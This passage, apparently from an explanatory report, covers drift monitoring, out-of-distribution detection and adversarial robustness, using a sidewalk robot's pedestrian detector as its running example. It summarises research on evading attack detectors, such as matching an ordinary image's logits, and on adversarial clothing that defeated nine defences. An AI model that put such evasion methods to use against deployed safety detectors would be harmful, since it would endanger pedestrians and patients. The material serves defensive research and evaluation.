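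Dolin and colleagues propose one test for a change in the data and another for a drop in performance larger than a tolerance based on what matters clinically. Further tests look for groups of patients who are worse affected than the average suggests. A detected change in the data triggers the performance test. This order saves testing, but it is safe only if the data test includes recent labels, since otherwise a change in the correct answers alone would never trigger the performance test. Dolin and colleagues recognise that scarce labels are an open problem at every stage.

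Such monitoring might find a decline like the one in a risk model used by the US Veterans Health Administration. The model scores more than five million veterans for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and the agency flags the top 10% as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with outcomes. The share of flagged veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which corresponded to about 18,288 more false positives. The share did not decline significantly between 2016 and 2018, but it was down to 15.7% for the 2019 scores. Only 1.4 points of the four-point fall came between 2019 and 2020, the comparison Kolla and colleagues use to isolate the early COVID-19 pandemic.

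The outcome becoming rarer would explain nearly all of the decline, so the figures don't mean the model got much worse at ranking patients. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the model kept flagging a tenth of all veterans. In both 2016 and 2020, it caught about 48% of those who went into hospital or died. With that share constant, the rarer outcome alone would lower the proportion of correct flags from 18.3% to about 14.4%. The false positives still matter to anyone who plans care from the list, but an alarm based on the share of cases caught would not have gone off, so a developer has to choose which measure to monitor as well as how much change to tolerate.

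Input monitoring would have raised many alarms, because 19 of the model's inputs shifted noticeably, including office visits and blood pressure. But when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to drift, its performance declined just as much.

Not every deployed model declines. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* followed a model that predicts how long surgical operations will take, and found no measurable decline over ten months that included a period of high staff turnover. It is hard to know whether decline is typical, because most studies examine drift in research datasets rather than in live models, as *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out.

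### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from the robot's drift monitor means only that recent frames differ from the reference. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a website that suddenly gets fewer visits from young users. If a temporary marketing campaign brought in older shoppers, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale changed young users' behaviour, the model needs retraining, and if a data pipeline broke, the pipeline needs repair. The drift statistic is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check information from outside the model, such as error logs and campaign dates.

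For the robot, a sensible order would be:

1. **Limit the harm.** Reduce the robot's speed, or keep it to daytime work, until someone knows the cause.
2. **Diagnose.** Check the equipment first, because that is quick. Compare one robot with the others, since a dirty lens affects one machine and winter affects them all. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI, uses missing inputs and delayed data as signs that the workflow has changed rather than the patients.
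3. **Label.** Have people check a random sample of recent frames. With 300 independent frames, a rise in the error rate from 3.6% to 6.8% would show up about four times in five.
4. **Repair or retrain.** Retraining on images from a faulty camera would only teach the network to expect the fault. If the street has really changed, add the new frames to the old ones and test the result on both, so that the network doesn't get better at winter by getting worse at summer.
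5. **Restrict or stop.** If retraining doesn't bring the error within the tolerance, remove the failing conditions from the operating domain. Without night work, the robot's error rate is 2%. If the company can't identify which conditions are failing, it should stop the robots.

After retraining, the monitor needs a new reference sample, or it will keep raising alarms about winter data until spring. But if the company replaces the reference automatically every month, a slow decline may never trigger an alarm, because each month differs only slightly from the last. So the company should also keep one old reference permanently.

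### Train in advance or wait for the alarm?

Monitoring doesn't prevent errors by itself. Even a good monitor needs time to accumulate evidence, and people then need more time to label data and retrain the model. In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the alarm came about 160 steps after the error passed the tolerance. If a step were one hour and the robot worked ten hours a day, it would drive for 16 days with an unacceptable error rate before anyone started labeling or retraining.

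Training in advance is therefore better when the company can predict a shift and collect examples of it, as it can with winter. If enough labelled night photographs reduced the network's night error from 10% to 4%, the winter error rate would be 3.2% instead of 6.8% from the first dark evening onwards. The company could take those photographs with a person walking beside the robot, ready to press the stop button.

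*Data augmentation*, or training on altered copies of existing photographs, is cheaper. A program can darken a summer photograph or add streaks of rain, and the original labels still apply as long as the people remain visible. But darkening an image doesn't add headlight glare or reflections from wet paving, so the network learns only the winter conditions the developer thought to simulate. The test set should therefore consist of real photographs, even if much of the training set is simulated.

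Training in advance makes less sense for a shift that may never happen, such as a move to a city the company hasn't chosen yet. It is impossible for concept drift, because nobody could have labelled scooter riders as pedestrians before the company decided that they were. For these changes, and to check whether the winter training worked, the company would do best to have people label a random sample of frames every week, whether or not a drift test has raised an alarm. Between samples, the tests on unlabelled frames can show where to look for trouble. Scores for single unusual frames, which belong to generic detection, can prompt the robot to stop immediately.

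## What can generic detection do when the threat is not known in advance?

The last line of the robot company's ranking was "something nobody listed". The company can't simulate such a threat or collect photographs of it, but it has plenty of ordinary frames. Generic detection scores each new frame by how much it differs from these and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Researchers usually call this *out-of-distribution detection*. The term comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

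### Four ways to score a frame

Suppose the robot's network sorts whatever it finds into pedestrian, cyclist or street furniture. Its last layer produces one number per class, a *logit* z, and the *softmax* formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities. Logits of 6, 2 and 1 give "pedestrian" 97.6%, while logits of 2, 1 and 1 give it 57.6%, so the company might flag anything below 80%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower scores. But the score is a poor measure of confidence by itself. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

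Softmax also discards information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 1, −3 and −4 give "pedestrian" 97.6% again, although all three are 5 lower than before, which may mean the network has found little evidence for any class. The *energy* score keeps the overall level:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

It is about −6.0 for the first set of logits and −1.0 for the lower set, and the company would flag high values.

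A third kind of score uses the *features*, the few hundred or few thousand numbers that the network calculates just before the logits. Call them h(x). From the training photographs, the company calculates the average features μ of each class and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together. The *Mahalanobis* score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for that variation:

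$$M(x)=\min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k)$$

In an invented example, two features, apparent height and apparent width, have a correlation of 0.9 because people who are closer look both taller and wider. A shape two standard deviations above average on both features gets a score of 4.2. A shape two standard deviations above average in height and two below in width gets a score of 80, although its ordinary distance from the average is the same. A simpler alternative measures the distance to the nearest training photographs in feature space.

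The last score compares the network's answers before and after a program simplifies the image, for instance by blurring it or reducing the number of colours:

$$D(x)=\sum_k\big|\,p_k(x)-p_k(\text{simplified }x)\,\big|$$

If blurring lowers "pedestrian" from 95% to 90% and the other classes gain the difference, D is 0.10. If a faint perturbation has pushed "pedestrian" down to 5% and blurring brings it back to 70%, D is 1.30. A printed patch is much coarser, so it would probably survive the blur.

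All of these scores come from research on classifiers. But if a detector like the robot's misses a person, it draws no box, so there is no class probability or energy to check. The company can calculate a distance score for the whole frame, but one small person changes the frame's features only slightly.

### Thresholds and fallbacks

With no examples of the unknown threat, the company has to set the threshold by the number of false alarms it can accept. It could score 10,000 ordinary frames that it didn't use in training and set the threshold at the value that 100 of them exceed. The false-alarm rate would then be 1%, at least while conditions match those frames, but the company still wouldn't know how many unusual frames the detector will catch.

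The choice of outlier rule can greatly change how much data is flagged. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) applied two standard outlier rules to readings from 12 people with diabetes. On average, one rule flagged 11.9% of a patient's data and the other 3.2%. They stress that flagged readings can be real and medically important.

A system that withholds its answer *abstains*, and something else then has to happen. The robot could slow down, stop, rely on its distance sensor, or ask a remote operator. At ten frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average, so the robot can't stop for each one. It might slow down after one flagged frame, stop if most frames in the next half-second are also flagged, and call an operator if the problem lasts. (Neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms come in runs, and waiting for several flags removes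 fewer of them than one might hope.)

Abstaining also needs a penalty, or a system that always abstained would get the best possible score. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) counts a defence as robust on an image only if it answers the unaltered image correctly and either abstains or answers correctly on every permitted alteration, so abstaining on an unaltered image counts as an error.

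### Most alarms will be false

Suppose the company's fleet processes 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are abnormal, and the detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 95 true alarms and 0.05 × 999,900 ≈ 50,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 527 is real. If a person needs ten seconds to check each alarm, checking them all takes 139 hours a day, or about 17 full-time staff.

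Lowering the false-alarm rate helps, but the rate has to be very low. The figures in the table are for a detector that still catches 95% of abnormal inputs, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally misses more.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
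| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

The usual measure of a detector, *AUROC*, doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare abnormal inputs are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. To account for rarity, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report a measure based on the share of alarms that are real. When they used the highest class probability to find a digit classifier's mistakes, AUROC was 97%, but the second measure was only 48%. Mistakes made up 1.7% of those images, which is 170 times the share of abnormal inputs in the robot example.

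An alarm that is right one time in 527 is worth acting on if the burden of responding is less than 1/527 of the harm that the response prevents in a real case. Slowing down for a second probably meets this condition, but calling an operator probably doesn't, at least for a small robot at walking pace.

### A horse, a fog and a patch

People expect a generic detector to catch at least three different things. The first is an unfamiliar kind of object, such as a horse on the pavement. The second is a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions, such as a pedestrian in thick fog, whom the network may well still recognize correctly. The third is a familiar object in familiar conditions where part of the image is designed to produce a wrong answer, such as a pedestrian wearing an adversarial patch.

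Scores work best when unfamiliar inputs are very different from the familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When they trained a newsgroup classifier on 15 of 20 subjects, the AUROC for detecting posts on the other five was only 75%.

They also trained a program to label parts of speech in newspaper text, then tested it on tweets and blogs in the same language. AUROC was 80% for words from tweets and 61% for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. A low AUROC doesn't necessarily matter here, because the company cares about errors rather than unfamiliarity, which is what the score measures. A familiar word may be just as easy to label in a blog as in a newspaper.

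*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes several problems with the standard benchmarks. Some test sets that are meant to contain only unfamiliar objects include classes from the training data. The paper also cites work with a cleaner dataset, in which leading detectors responded more to changed conditions than to new kinds of object, and progress on detecting new objects had been minimal. The robot's detector could therefore flag every foggy frame and ignore a horse in bright sunshine.

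OpenOOD, the leading benchmark suite, includes both of those shifts but no attacks, so Lorenz and colleagues added some. They tested 16 detectors that a developer can attach to a finished network. One attack was PGD, and another changed a small square of the image by any amount, much like a patch. The attacks tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector. The table gives AUROC for some of the scores described above. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

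| Score | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ImageNet | Small square, CIFAR-10 | Small square, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 43.6 | 4.1 | 74.7 | 22.2 |
| Energy | 39.6 | 0.1 | 73.8 | 10.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2 | 55.7 | 75.0 | 48.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 99.95 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, a variant | 82.7 | 95.2 | 75.8 | 51.0 |

An AUROC of 0.1% is much worse than guessing and means that attacked images nearly always looked more ordinary than unaltered ones. This is probably because PGD keeps raising the loss long after the answer has become wrong, which makes the network extremely confident in its wrong answer, and the first two scores treat confidence as a sign of familiarity.

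Lorenz and colleagues conclude that all 16 detectors were inadequate, although they credit the two Mahalanobis methods with partial success on ImageNet against PGD, the small square and a one-step attack. That seems a little generous, since each method performed close to chance against one of the three. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the Mahalanobis score missed 48% of the PGD attacks.

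### Broken detectors, 2017 to 2020

The attackers in that test didn't know about the detector. Researchers have known since at least 2017 that detectors perform much worse when attackers know about them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows its training method but has no copy, and one who has the whole system. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed. With access to the whole system, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten.

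One detector worked on MNIST because attacked digits differed from ordinary ones in the directions in which the images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the black border around each digit, where the pixels are zero until a standard attack changes them slightly. An attacker can leave the border alone, and the photographs in CIFAR-10 don't have one. Another detector measured how densely training examples surrounded an image in feature space. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images looked *more* typical by this measure than the originals.

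The strongest of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the network and flagged images for which the answers varied. It caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 by an attacker who didn't know about it. It still caught 60% of the altered images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for it, and would have looked fairly sound if they had stopped there. They then designed a perturbation to work against many randomly reduced networks at once, which fooled the detector 98% of the time. The changes to CIFAR-10 images had to be about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

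*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences from one conference, most of which weren't detectors. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which prevent attacks like PGD from calculating a useful direction in which to change the pixels. This makes inputs that fool the model harder to find but doesn't remove them. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step that blocked the calculation with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the defence's random choices, and got around six of the seven completely and the other partly.

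Their advice on threat models is useful for the robot company:

- Assume that the attacker at least knows the network's design and training method and can send it queries. This is realistic for the robot.
- Don't assume a limit on the attacker's computing power. A defence isn't more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.
- Make a claim that somebody can test, with a stated accuracy, size of change and level of access.
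- Design the adaptive attack after the defence is final, and design a new one if the defence changes.

A tester should suspect obfuscated gradients if a one-step attack beats a many-step one, if random guessing finds attacks that PGD missed, or if an attacker with no limit on the changes still sometimes fails.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around all 13 of the defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project that NIST's taxonomy cites. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence.

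One of the 13 was a detector that added random noise to an image and flagged it if the network's confidence in its original answer dropped too much. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks with ε = 8/255. PGD produces abnormally confident answers, which noise weakens. Attacks that make the smallest possible change stop just past the point where the answer flips, so noise can flip it back. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both problems by altering the attacked image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from a different class. This cut the detection rate to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, it fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged ordinary images.

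The same attack threatens most of the scores above. Highest class probability and energy depend only on the logits, so an attacked image with the logits of an ordinary image gets the same score. If the attacker matches the features instead, the distance scores will match too. Tramèr and colleagues expect this attack to work less well on adversarially trained networks. Perfect matches may also be difficult to achieve, especially with a printed pattern under changing light, but the attacker only needs a score below the threshold.

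They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. The robot company therefore can't rely on a standard test suite and has to pay somebody to study its particular detector.

### Is detection any easier than getting the answer right?

Tramèr's 2021 paper proves that detecting attacked images is, in one sense, hardly easier than classifying them correctly. Many researchers had turned to detection because they thought it would be easier.

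Take a detector that is robust on a photograph x up to distance ε. It gives the right answer on x, and on every image within ε of x it either gives the right answer or abstains. You can turn it into a classifier that never needs to abstain on an attacked version of x:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives an answer, return that answer.
2. If it abstains, search all images within ε/2 of the incoming one until you find an image on which it answers. Return that answer.

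Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of the incoming image and the detector answers on x. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, where the detector never gives a wrong answer. So the new classifier is right on every attack up to ε/2. The argument has the same form as the standard result that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

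Published claims about detectors can be checked by comparing the classifiers they imply with the best known ones. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against perturbations of size 2.9, measured by straight-line distance between images. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at size 1.45, but the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of the detectors' developers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

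The proof's main limit is that it ignores how much computation is needed. Nobody knows a practical way to carry out the search in step 2 for a neural network, so a robust detector could exist without giving anyone a classifier they could run. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use such extra computation to make classifiers more robust either, and that the limiting factor seems to be training data. So a surprisingly good detector deserves as much suspicion as a surprisingly good classifier. That seems a fair reason to demand a stronger test, though it doesn't prove any particular claim false.

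The proof also doesn't carry over directly to patches. It assumes that two changes of size ε/2 add up to at most one change of size ε, but two small patches in different places don't make one larger patch. The proof also covers only worst-case attacks, so it gives no reason to doubt that a detector can catch fog, horses or weaker attacks.

### Attackers who don't know about the detector

Tests against unaware attackers are still common. ROAST covers attacks that alter sensor readings on their way to systems that predict a patient's blood glucose, risk of death or risk of sepsis. Ordinary readings vary so much between patients that a detector trained on everyone may accept an altered reading as normal. Elnawawy and colleagues therefore trained detectors only on data from the patients whose predictions the attacks affected least, including some attacked readings. The share of attacks the detectors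 caught rose by an average of 16.2% when the attacker had no inside knowledge of the prediction model, and by 3.93% when the attacker knew it fully.

Even that second attacker did not know about the detector, which makes it the weakest of the three kinds of attacker in Carlini and Wagner's scheme. The results may therefore apply to criminals who reuse a standard attack, but they don't show what would happen once an attacker learns about the detector.

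### What is a flag worth?

Generic detection still has several advantages. The highest class probability needs no extra pass through the network, and a developer can add any of these scores to a finished product without retraining the network. The 2021 survey still called the highest class probability a hard baseline to beat. This score also catches some of the network's ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a correct answer got a higher probability than a wrong one in 93% of random pairs. Dirty lenses and strange weather, which don't adapt to the threshold, will cause most of the robot's problems, and many attackers will be careless.

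The main objection to generic detection is that it flags a suspect reading without supplying the correct one. In the system that Elnawawy and colleagues describe, the patient may review a flagged reading or the device may measure again. But an attacker who controls the link from the sensor could falsify the second reading too, and a patient in a hurry may accept any plausible number.

The robot has an easier fallback, because it can usually stop safely. If it is halfway across a road or on a tram line, it should instead move slowly to the kerb under the control of its distance sensor. Automatic stopping also gives the neighbour who hates robots a new way to disrupt them, because a strange enough poster might halt every robot that passes. An operator should be able to clear a repeated alarm for one location after checking what caused it.

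The company can also use flagged frames to find threats that its ranking left out. At the rates in the base-rate example, 500 randomly chosen flags would include only about one real abnormality, so reviewers should start with the most extreme scores and look for groups of similar frames. If they find a dozen horses near the same riding school, or the same odd pattern on several jackets, the company can add that specific threat to its ranking and build a defense against it. A week without such findings is much weaker evidence that no threat exists, because an attack that scores below the threshold isn't flagged. The company therefore has to keep auditing a random sample of accepted frames.

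## What happens when the system meets a threat it was not built for?

The robot company's threat model could be wrong in several ways. The company might plan for a patch the size of a dinner plate and then encounter someone wearing the pattern from neck to ankle. It might train against faint noise and then face an attack that warps the image. Or it might prepare for natural changes, such as winter weather, and then face a fraudster who deliberately tries to fool the system.

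### The same attack, but bigger

A defence can fail when an attack is only slightly stronger than the developer assumed. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that classified 1,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and took a vote. It withstood a well-known attack at a low setting but failed when the attacker raised that setting slightly.

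*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* reports something similar for FNC, the defence that limits the size of a detector's features. With patches of the usual size, FNC helps even when the attacker knows about it. When the patch's edges were 1.5 times as long (2.25 times the area), FNC gave no significant benefit against an attacker who knew about it, even though it makes no assumption about patch size. Against attackers who didn't know about FNC, average precision (AP) stayed above 60.

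Carrying a huge board along a pavement would look odd, but clothes can carry a pattern over most of the body. The researchers printed several sets of shirts and trousers, and two people wore them while turning in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows how often the detector, Faster R-CNN, failed to draw a confident and accurate box around the wearer. The researchers designed the first set of clothes against the undefended detector, and the second against that detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC at once.

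| Defence | Missed, first set | Missed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training on bounded perturbations | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD (looks for dense, busy areas) | 25% | 70% |
| UDF (adds a protective frame around the image) | 73% | 81% |
| LGS | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| APE (limits features in suspicious areas) | 92% | 95% |
| SAC | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 96% | 96% |
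| FNC | 95% | 98% |

When the wearer faced the camera, the second set succeeded in over 80% of frames, no matter which defence was used. A person walking towards the robot would face its camera in the same way.

The adversarially trained detector did best, although it had trained only on perturbations that changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. In a digital version of the test, however, its AP fell from 93.7 for people in randomly patterned clothes to 62.7 when the pattern was designed against the undefended detector, and to 6.0 when the pattern was designed against the adversarially trained detector.

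The percentages are only approximate. Both people were tall and in their twenties, and every percentage is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames, many of them nearly alike. But the defences failed so badly that a larger test is unlikely to show that they work. The experiment shows that one outfit can defeat all nine, but not how many attackers would make the effort to use one, or how well a detector trained on whole-body patterns would do.

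Drift can also exceed what the company assumed, for instance if it trains the robot for dusk and the robot is still out at midnight. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) points out that earlier benchmarks of shifted images didn't analyse each degree of shift separately, even when they included several levels of severity. An average over levels can hide the point at which accuracy collapses, so the company should plot its error rate against the light level instead of reporting one figure for "night".

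### A different attack

Training against one attack protects unevenly against others. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on altered images kept within a set straight-line distance (ℓ2 norm) of the originals. Its accuracy was 70% under that attack, 45% under one that altered colours, and 2% under one that slightly warped the image.

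The obvious remedy is to train against several attacks at once, but the developer then has to decide what "robust to several attacks" means. Let 𝒮₁ to 𝒮ₙ be the sets of changes that the n attacks allow. The developer can minimise the average loss over the attacks:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

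or the loss under whichever attack is worst for each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The average and the worst case can favour different networks. Suppose one network gets 10% of images wrong under a first attack and 50% under a second, while another gets the same 35% of images wrong under both. The first network has the better average (30%), but an attacker who can choose between the attacks will beat it at least 50% of the time. The average suits a developer who expects a random mix of reused attacks, and the worst case suits one who expects an attacker to look for the weakest point.

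*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* uses a simple invented task to explain why defending against one of the attacks can conflict with defending against another. The right answer is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the answer, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the answer and random variation with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has the same sign as the answer more than 99% of the time.

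Suppose one attacker can change every feature by 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, but it reverses the lean of all the weak ones, so their sum is almost always wrong. A second attacker can make changes that add up to no more than 2, which is enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but barely moves the weak features' sum, which averages 300. A classifier must rely on the strong feature to resist the first attacker and on the weak ones to resist the second. The paper proves that no classifier can have an average error rate below 50% over the two attacks, which is the same rate it would get by always answering +1.

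Very roughly, a pedestrian detector that relies on the outline of the head and shoulders would resist faint noise, but a sticker could spoil the outline. A detector that adds up faint clues from all over the body would have the opposite problem. The proof shows that such a conflict can exist, but real images offer more kinds of evidence than the task in the proof, so not every pair of attacks necessarily has one.

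### What training against several attacks costs

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits. The ℓ1 limit restricts the total change to an image and lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstood every attack on it.

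| Trained against | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, worst case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, one combined attack | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Oddly, the network trained on the worst case had a poorer worst-case result than the one trained on the average. On MNIST, the order was reversed. Maini and colleagues conclude that both methods often produce poor compromises because they search for each kind of attack separately. Their own method, in the last row, runs a single search and chooses among the three kinds at every step.

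With this method, the network was only 2.7 points less accurate against ℓ∞ perturbations than a network trained for them alone, and slightly more accurate against ℓ2 perturbations than a network trained only for those. The gap was much larger on MNIST, where accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the network trained only against that attack. So training against several attacks doesn't always reduce accuracy against each one, and a developer has to measure the loss to know how large it is.

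Even a complete list of single attacks leaves out combinations. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* trained a CIFAR-10 network against both faint noise and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could use only one of them on each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

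### Attacks that weren't on the list

Several benchmarks test networks on attacks they were not trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced four new attacks and found that the defences of the time provided little protection. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but under the worst-case attack every model did worse than random guessing.

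More recently, Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against a single attack and tested them on 12. A network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations averaged 48.7% accuracy over the 12 attacks, but it withstood all of them on only 1.3% of images. The best variant withstood all 12 on 8.4% of images, which is below the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten classes. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a network's average accuracy even though an attacker able to choose among the attacks could make it fail on more than 90% of images.

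### Adding a defence after release

If a company can't list every attack in advance, it matters how quickly it responds to new ones. Dai and colleagues define a goal with three numbers: a maximum loss under known attacks, a looser maximum under new ones, and a deadline for bringing the loss under a new attack down to the first maximum. The robot company might accept missing up to 5% of pedestrians under known attacks and up to 30% under a new one, with no more than two weeks to get back to 5%.

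The simplest response is to continue training the network on the new attack alone, but the network then loses its robustness to the old ones, as happened with the person detectors that Bayer and colleagues trained. When Dai and colleagues added a warping attack, accuracy under the original ℓ2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they next added ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy under warping fell from 54.5% to 11.2%. After they added a fourth attack, the network withstood all four on 2.5% of images.

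They propose adding a penalty to the training loss, both before release and in each update:

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here m is the number of training images, and h gives the network's logits. The maximum is over every altered version x′ of the image that the known attack allows. The penalty discourages large changes in the logits under attack, even when the network's answer stays right. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

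Before the network was trained on any warped images, the penalty raised its accuracy on them from 2.1% to 48.2%. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and doubled the initial training time to about 17 hours. For the robot company, the penalty might keep a detector weakened but usable while the company prepares an update.

The penalty made less difference once the developers knew about all four attacks. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images on which each approach withstood all four.

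| Approach | Withstood all four | Total training | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with the penalty, on a mixture of known attacks | 34.9% | 26.9 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Updates without it, on the worst known attack for each image | 36.0% | 26.8 hours | 8.5 hours |
| One training run on the worst of all four | 37.4% | 61.1 hours | – |

On two other image collections, training from scratch did better than updating. Dai and colleagues say it remains unclear which approach is best.

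The theoretical argument for the penalty is that the difference in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the logits, plus a small term for sampling error. But training on the first attack directly reduces only that attack's part of the sum, so this bound doesn't guarantee anything about an attack the network hasn't seen. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes from the experiments, which used small images and classifiers rather than street scenes and detectors.

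An extra five hours of computation probably wouldn't matter much to the robot company, because it would need far longer to notice the attack, reproduce it, and test the new network on the pavement.

### Expecting weather and meeting an attacker

Preparations for drift do little against a deliberate attack. If an attacker's patch appears in one frame out of 10,000, a random weekly sample of 300 frames has about a 3% chance of including it. Training on harmless obstructions is also no substitute for training on hostile ones. Rao and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network with patches of random noise gave it almost no protection against optimised patches.

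Adding random changes to adversarial training can give the company some protection against threats it didn't plan for, but it can also weaken protection against the threat it did plan for. Dai and colleagues tried a version of their penalty that used random noise instead of an attack. For the network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, this raised accuracy under warping from 6.3% to 42.3%. However, accuracy under the attack used in training fell from 51.0% to 40.6%, and clean accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

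### Expecting an attacker and meeting the weather

Adversarial training might help with harmless changes, since it discourages a network from depending on faint details. The clothing experiment offers a hint of this. On people in harmless, randomly patterned clothes, the adversarially trained version of Faster R-CNN had an AP of 93.7, compared with 88.5 for the ordinary one. For another detector, FCOS, the AP was 91.6 with adversarial training and 63.7 without. But the adversarially trained detectors may have been better detectors to begin with, and patterned clothes on computer-generated people are a poor test of how a detector handles changes such as rain. The adversarially trained detector also seemed to get worse at finding people as they moved further away.

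Defences against patches can make detection much worse when there is no attack. SAC, which removes areas that look like patches, reduced AP on those harmless clothes from 88.5 to 48.5, presumably because it treated the patterns as patches and removed much of the person. If large, busy prints became common, a robot with this defence could become more dangerous than one without it.

Broader comparisons of ordinary shifts go back to Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021), who examined over two hundred models under very similar conditions. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) summarises the evidence of that time as showing that special training and additional data improve performance on unfamiliar images but don't fully close the gap with familiar ones.

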